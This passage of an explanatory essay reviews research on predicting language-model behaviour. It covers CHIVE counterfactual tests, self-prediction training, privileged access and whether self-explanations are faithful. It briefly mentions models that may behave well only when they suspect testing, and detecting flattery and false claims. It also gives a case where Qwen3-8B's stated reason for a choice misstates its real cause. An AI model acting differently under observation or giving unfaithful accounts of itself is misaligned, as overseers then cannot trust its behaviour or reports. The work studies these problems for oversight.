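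This resembles the result of Sclar and colleagues, who could identify a prompt's format from a model's activations but couldn't use this to tell which format would do better. In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers argues that the test favours methods that read only text, because every cause it includes can be changed by editing the prompt. The tools might be more useful where nobody can write a suitable edit, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

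### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to make these forecasts about themselves, Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Each claim came after one of the model's own conversations, and the model had to answer yes or no. The claims for Qwen3-8B came from about 22,000 investigations, which cost roughly 90 cents each.

One test used a kind of prompt that was absent from the training data. The researchers added a hint to a question and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. In one version, a user gave their own opinion while asking whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's suggested answer. Half the hints had changed the model's answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracies below are calculated from the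 published true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Forecaster | Qwen3-8B, Reddit | Qwen3-8B, exam | Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit | Qwen3.5-397B, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, untrained | 50% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| The model itself, trained | 87% | 65% | 56% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8, reading the conversation | 78% | 83% | 65% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its answer would change, and Qwen3.5-397B almost always predicted that it wouldn't. Training improved both models' predictions, although the larger model still predicted a change too rarely. This hurt its accuracy more than its AUROC, which depends only on how it ranked the cases. Opus had an advantage on the exam questions because knowing the subject helps predict whether an answer will change. The hints pointed to random options, including the right one, and a model is more likely to keep an answer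 that was already right.

The trained models also did much better than the untrained ones on new CHIVE investigations. Some of these used WildChat, like the training data, and others used PETRI, a program in which one model leads another through long scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour. On every set, the trained models' AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus's. Their training therefore generalised to new prompts, new behaviours and a new source of conversations, which is a much harder test than any that the formatting rules or letter preferences passed.

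Opus reached this level without any training on the target's behaviour. Much of its success must therefore come from general knowledge about text and language models, such as knowing that names like "max" and "min" are misleading in that function. By contrast, an observer has to learn the effects of formats and option letters separately for each model.

### Whether a model has inside knowledge

A model that predicts itself well may have privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that outsiders lack, or it may have learned from examples how it tends to behave. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then tested both on new claims about Qwen. They did the same with claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so neither showed an advantage from privileged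 access.

Results from other studies conflict on privileged access. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction in a hint test with the same two models, while Felix Binder and colleagues found none in a hint test with a different pair. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that more data is needed to detect it when the behaviours are so varied.

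*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a large advantage on a different task. A version of Qwen3.6-27B, trained to answer questions about its own behaviour, had an average AUROC of 0.907 at detecting problems such as flattery and false claims. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. But another outside model, which did not have this training, scored 0.828 by reading the conversations, so the two larger models may have done badly for reasons other than a lack of inside information.

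### Cases the test leaves out

CHIVE's claims leave out every edit that changed the behaviour by between 15 and 50 points. This avoids many unreliable labels, because with 30 responses to each prompt, chance alone can produce a difference of about 25 points when the true rates are equal and near 50%. But many real effects fall in this range, such as the 27-point gap between paragraph and bullet list when GPT-5.2 played a program that always cooperated. A forecaster who can separate very large effects from very small ones may do much worse with effects in this range.

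The main results also leave out behaviour that seemed to shift for no clear reason. A judge model rated how concrete each proposed cause was, and Karvonen and colleagues kept only claims that scored at least 3 out of 4, which removed between a third and two thirds of them. They give the example of a story's heroine whose name changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor edits. They didn't expect anyone to be able to predict such changes from a property of the model that people can currently describe. These changes would count as irregular wording effects, so removing them could make a model look more regular than it is.

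They then repeated the tests without the filters. On all 4,433 claims about Gemma, Opus's AUROC was a few points lower, and the tools still didn't help. The trained models now scored slightly higher than Opus, Qwen3-8B by 0.015 and Qwen3.5-397B by 0.033. On the claims with the vaguest causes, they scored 0.848 and 0.852, compared with 0.822 and 0.811 for Opus. Much of the behaviour that the filter removed was therefore predictable.

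The forecasters may have succeeded by judging how drastic each edit was, without knowing the causes. Replacing the whole plot of a story will probably change the heroine's name, but replacing one adjective probably won't. A forecaster could get many such predictions right without any idea what the new name would be. Knowing how close a choice between options was helped in the same limited way.

Even the unfiltered set is selective, because it includes only investigations that the verification judge had already accepted. The forecasters therefore never saw behaviour that Opus couldn't explain by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories.

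Another of their filters provides more direct evidence of regularity. An agent received a description of each edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and made the edit again in its own way. Between 88% and 90% of the claims held up, so most of these large effects depended on the edit's meaning rather than its exact wording, as the coarse-categories reply would predict. These claims had already passed the filter for concrete causes, so the figure would probably be lower for all claims.

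Nobody knows how accurate a forecaster could be. Opus got about a quarter of the claims about Gemma wrong. In some of those cases, Gemma's behaviour may follow rules that a better forecaster could learn, and in others it may be impossible to predict without running the prompt.

### Asking the model for an explanation

Instead of working out a rule from outside, an observer could ask the model why it acted as it did, but the answer can badly mislead. In one CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Its written reasoning said it picked *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was popular. Yet the model picked it in 30 of 30 runs when it was first in the list and in only 4 when it was last. An observer who believed the stated reason would have predicted that moving the show would make no difference.

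Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of this kind in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Seven models made yes-or-no predictions from two to four facts, for example whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million given its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers ran every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. They then asked each model how the facts would have to differ for it to give the other answer.

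The changes the models suggested nearly always worked, but they were far larger than necessary. To get a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible value for every feature 46% of the time. That answer is correct, but an observer learns almost nothing from it about an ordinary house. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested changes that were too small. On a task about people's incomes, the share of suggestions that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. The reasoning models could compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle for them.

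*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, reached a more favourable conclusion. Other models predicted a model's answers to related inputs, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. An explanation such as "I predicted heart disease because of the high blood pressure" can help an observer predict the model's answers for most patients, even if the model can't give the exact pressure at which its answer would change. The 2025 study tested only whether the model could give that exact point, while the 2026 study counted any improvement in prediction.

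The kind of task matters too. The inputs in the 2026 study were structured tables, which limit the possible causes to a few listed features. In CHIVE's long conversations, almost any phrase could be the cause, and before extra training, the models' explanations didn't help any of five forecasters. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the models on the findings of the investigations to name causes and suggest edits that would test them. The new explanations helped weak forecasters, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong ones. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that the reliability of explanations depends heavily on the model and the dataset.

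Training seems to work better when the question is narrow. Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether their answer would change without a planted hint. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports that the trained explanations kept matching the model's behaviour as it changed, which they would not have done if the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour. But these models only had to judge the effect of one known hint, whereas the models in the CHIVE experiment had to find the cause themselves.

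*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of self-explanations overlook variation between runs. If the same prompt can produce a different answer next time, a single mismatch doesn't show that the explanation was wrong. Mayne and colleagues checked for this in their 2025 study by asking Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, using random sampling. Its answers were stable except for people close to the point where the model's answer changed, and 91.4% of the suggestions that had failed under the original wording failed under all 50 others. An observer who recorded the model's answers under one wording could therefore have predicted most of its answers under the rest, although the model couldn't describe where its answers changed.
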